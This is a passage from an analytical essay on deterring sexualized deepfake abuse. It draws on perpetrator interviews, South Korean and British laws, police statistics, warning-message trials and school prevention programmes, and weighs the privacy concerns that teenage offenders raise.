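The ten Australian perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* gave similar reasons. Luca made fake sexual pictures of male friends for their stag parties and enjoyed the attention. Louis said his friends admired his skill. Revenge came up only where a relationship had ended or someone had rejected an advance. Seven of the ten had also shared real intimate images without consent, so for most of them the new tools extended something they already did.

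In a survey of 213 heterosexual men in Australia, reported in *Exploring a potential link between personality traits*, those who minimised or excused sexual violence were more willing to make non-consensual synthetic sexual images in imagined scenarios. In a British survey reported by the technology news site DIGIT, people who found it acceptable to make, view, share and sell these images were more likely to be men under 45 who used pornography and held misogynistic views.

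People condemn viewing less than making or sharing. The ten-country survey asked whether each act should be a crime, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Sharing a synthetic video of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than watching one. Paying someone to make a video scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself, perhaps because people saw the payment as a sign of malice. On average, people in every country still leaned towards making viewing a crime.

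### What deterrence requires

Punishment can deter someone from requesting or viewing these images only if they know that what they plan is a crime, think they will probably be caught, and expect a serious penalty that comes soon. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sentence.

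Certainty is low for this offence. Of the 15 victims in the Australian interviews, three went to the police, who took no action. One officer advised a woman to change her phone number. In South Korea, police made arrests in 48% of cases involving fake sexual material in 2023, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024), and about half of the offenders who went to trial received suspended sentences. If one victim in five reported the abuse and police solved 48% of those cases, about one offender in ten would be caught:

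0.20 × 0.48 ≈ 0.10

Fewer than one in 20 would go to prison. This calculation combines data from two countries and rests on only 15 interviews. But it also leaves out victims who never discover the images, so the real risk of prison could be even lower.

None of the ten perpetrators had faced any legal penalty. One of them, Eugene, had put fake sexual pictures of a former partner on three dating apps, and he avoided using any photo "that could be traced to me". Fear of being caught affected which photo he chose but did not stop him. Another man, Jesse, knew he was causing harm but felt "out of control" with anger after a break-up. Even a 15-year sentence like James Strahler's might not have stopped Jesse.

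Slow investigations weaken deterrence further. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) quotes Heo Min-sook, a researcher at South Korea's National Assembly, as saying that images devastate victims' lives online while the justice system is still trying to identify offenders.

### Laws on making, requesting and viewing

South Korean law used to cover only material made "for the purpose of dissemination", so, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it left out images that people made and kept to themselves. In September 2024 the National Assembly removed that condition and made it a crime to buy, keep or watch such material, punishable by up to three years in prison. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, published a year later, overlooks this law when it states that no country seemed to punish possession.

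Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime both to create a synthetic intimate image of an adult without consent and to request one, even if nobody fulfils the request. Covering unfulfilled requests matters on boards like 4chan's, where requests appear to have grown after MrDeepFakes closed. In the community that Medeiros and colleagues studied, fewer than 1% of requests received an image in reply, so a law that applied only to finished images would miss nearly all of those requesters.

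Both laws make more people punishable without making them much easier to find. People can post public requests on anonymous boards without giving their names. Viewers are even harder to identify, unless police seize a site's records or a suspect's phone. If 18% of adults have deliberately viewed these images, a country with 50 million adults has nine million viewers. Prosecutors could realistically pursue only a few of them, such as people who pay for images or collect them in large numbers.

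### What happened in South Korea

South Korea is the best place to see whether such a law works, because its police have published frequent counts. In August 2024 the public learned of Telegram chat rooms where members shared synthetic sexual images of people they knew. Police began a crackdown on 28 August, and the new law followed within weeks.

The table combines police figures from The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*, its later *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*, and The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*. The last row comes from The Korea Times, and the first weeks it covers overlap with the period in the row above.

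| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 27 August 2024 | 445 | 1.9 |
| 28 August to 25 September 2024 | 367 | 12.7 |
| 26 September to 14 October 2024 | 109 | 5.7 |
| 15 October to late November 2024 | 173 | 3.8 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 | 4.3 |

By the end of October 2024, police were saying that arrests had slowed the crime, according to The Asia Business Daily. But reports would probably have fallen anyway, because heavy news coverage of a scandal leads victims who had kept quiet for months to come forward at around the same time, and reports drop once they have done so. Over the following year, reports came in at more than twice the rate before the crackdown.

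This doesn't show that the law failed either, because the number of reports depends on more than the number of offences:

reports = incidents × share that victims discover × share of those that they report

Suppose there were 1,000 incidents a year and victims reported 5% of them, or 50. If the crackdown halved the incidents but raised the reporting rate to 20%, the police would receive 100 reports, twice as many as before. Victims were more likely to report once they saw police making arrests, and schools were more likely to warn pupils to look for images of themselves.

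Victim counts also include only cases that reached the police. The Star's *Police* (2024) gives 527 victims for 2021 to 2023 (about 176 a year), 59.8% of them teenagers. Little public attention in those years encouraged anyone to come forward.

Arrest figures mainly measure police work. Seol's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* reports 963 arrests in the first seven months of the crackdown, or about 137 a month, compared with about 34 a month earlier in 2024. ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, a summary of a Korean newspaper report, gives a rate of about 60 a month for January to July 2026. Arrests may have fallen because fewer people are offending, because police are making less effort, or because the remaining offenders are harder to catch.

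Police have at least made offenders more likely to be caught. They solved 3,411 of the 4,413 cybersex cases reported in the year to October 2025, according to The Korea Herald. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) reports that solved cases rose 50.1% from the previous year. These totals include other offences, such as secret filming. Police took only 221 of the 3,557 suspects into custody.

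Surveying Korean pupils anonymously with the same questions every year could show whether the abuse itself had fallen. Comparing the results with those from a similar country would help separate the effects of the law and the crackdown from the effects of changes in the tools.

### Warnings at the moment of searching

A warning can reach someone before he offends, without the police having to find him. The trial closest to this offence used a fake website that offered men aged 18 to 32 free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, randomly assigned 528 men who tried to enter it either to go straight to the site or to first see a message that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal.

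In the trial, 60% of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw a written warning and 38% of those who saw a written warning with an animation. The written warning therefore stopped about 28% of the men who would otherwise have tried to enter (17 of every 60). The trial measured only one decision, so some of the men may have looked for another site afterwards. The warning was about images of minors, and one about images of adults might have less effect.

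Larger studies concern people searching for child sexual abuse material. The pornographic site Pornhub showed British users who made such searches a warning and a chatbot that directed them to a helpline. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 82% of the 2.8 million users who saw these did not search for such material again in that session. Many people would have stopped after one search anyway, so the fall in the number of such searches during the evaluation is better evidence of an effect.

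Google's study had a comparison group. In February 2025 the company changed the message it shows above the results of these searches. The old one mostly told people how to report illegal material, while the new one stressed the consequences and offered confidential help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, took about 697,000 search sessions from nine countries where the message changed and 372,000 from five countries that had no message at all. They then calculated

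effect = change in the nine countries − change in the five countries

where the outcome was the share of sessions in which the user made another such search. The new message lowered that share by 3.8 percentage points. The benefit of having any warning could be larger, because the nine countries already had the old one.

The data cover 14 weeks after the change, and the effect was still there at the end. But each session lasted a day at most, so the researchers couldn't tell whether someone who stopped searching one day searched again the next. People clicked on a link to help in only 0.73% of sessions.

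Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran an experiment on a dark-web search engine, where people expect anonymity. For 70 days, searches for child abuse material produced one of nine messages. All eight persuasive messages drew more clicks to a self-help programme than the neutral one, and those about the harm to children drew the most. The share of warnings that led to a click rose from 8.73% in the previous 70 days to 15.67%. Clicking a link doesn't mean someone will stop, but the result suggests that a message about harm can affect people who don't fear being traced.

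### Would the warnings work here?

Civil society groups want to try warnings. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur (2025) examine how warnings could discourage searches for intimate images shared without consent, including synthetic ones. They report no experiment in their abstract. The report grew out of a working group of technology companies and victims' organisations, according to its publisher, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025).

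The results on child abuse material are a doubtful guide to deterring people who request or view synthetic sexual images. Nearly everyone knows that child abuse material is illegal and shameful, whereas searching for a nudifier is legal in most countries and many people treat the result as a joke. Google could truthfully warn British users that making the image is a crime, but it could warn American users only that publishing it is. Offers of therapy suit people who are distressed by their own desires, and Luca and Mark are not. Safe Online (2026) raises a similar problem with the existing messages, which mostly address people attracted to children although many viewers have other motives.

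Deterrence is more hopeful when the motive is curiosity, because someone who wants to see what the technology can do may lose interest when a message describes how it harmed a victim. Luca found his tool by searching Google, so a warning there would have appeared just before he used it.

Unpaid search results account for about a quarter of visits to the largest nudifiers. If a warning turned away 28% of those visitors, as the written message did on the fake site, total visits would fall by about 7%. Warnings in app stores, and from chatbots when they refuse to undress people, could deter more people. Warnings probably need to stay in place, since the British advertisements against attack-for-hire services worked only while they ran.

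### What schools can do

Schools can respond sooner than courts, and they deal with many of the offenders. Teenagers made up 80.8% of the suspects South Korean police arrested for these offences between January and November 2024. Yet Indicator reports that about 60% of teachers and students in an American survey said their school had not told them how it handles synthetic nudes. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of teenagers said school had taught them nothing about identifying fake content.

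Lessons for teenagers could directly address the belief that sexual content made with AI is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Among teenagers who had seen such content, 23% held this belief. Most teenagers don't need to be told that making it of someone without permission is wrong, as 82% of the same group thought it should be illegal.

The IWF (2025) evaluated Think Before You Share, a campaign that encouraged teenagers to resist pressure to share their own or anyone else's images. If such a campaign worked, it would mainly reduce re-posting, because its message applies more to classmates who receive a picture than to those who make one.

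The American programme Coaching Boys into Men suggests how to reach the people who make these images. Sports coaches held short weekly talks with their teams about respect and abuse, and researchers compared 16 high schools, some with the programme and some without. A year later, boys in the programme reported abusing girlfriends less than other boys did, and they were less likely to laugh along when friends behaved abusively. They were about as likely as other boys to say they would step in. The trial predates nudifiers, but it addressed the approval from friends that Luca and Louis described. A trial of lessons on synthetic images should likewise measure what pupils later do, because a questionnaire about their intentions could overstate or understate the effect.

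### Teenagers, privacy and anonymity

A law that punishes making or viewing these images will catch many children. South Korean police had arrested 573 suspects by late November 2024, and 94 of them were aged 10 to 13. Children that young cannot be criminally punished there, so longer sentences could not deter them. Older teenagers could suffer lasting damage from a sex offender record for something they did in a few minutes.

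Defenders of these laws can reply that doing nothing leaves the victims to suffer the consequences. After boys at a New Jersey school made fake nudes of more than 30 girls in 2023, the school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the others. A Louisiana school expelled a victim for starting a fight with the boy she blamed. But schools can impose penalties short of a criminal record. According to The Asia Business Daily, a Korean school committee ordered a pupil who had allegedly made and distributed images of three classmates to move to another school, which kept him away from the girls without waiting for a trial.

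The privacy objection concerns pictures that nobody else sees. Umbach, Henry and colleagues cite the philosopher Carl Öhman, who compares making such a picture, considered in isolation, to having a private sexual fantasy. He nevertheless concludes that the practice is wrong when considered as part of wider inequality between men and women. Enforcing a ban on private pictures could also mean searching phones with little reason for suspicion.

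Some people who make these videos probably keep them to themselves, since in the ten-country survey 1.0% of people had made a video and 0.7% had shared one. All ten Australian perpetrators had shared what they made, which suggests that private pictures seldom stay private, but people who shared images may have been more likely to join the study. Police could limit the intrusion by searching a phone only after a complaint about a particular person.

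Anonymity protects strangers on 4chan better than it protects people like Mark. Victims often know the perpetrator, and some can guess who he is from the photo he used or from who received the fake image. If Elena suspected Mark, British police could seize his phone before he sent the pictures to anyone, whereas Ohio police seized Strahler's phone only after he had begun sending images again.
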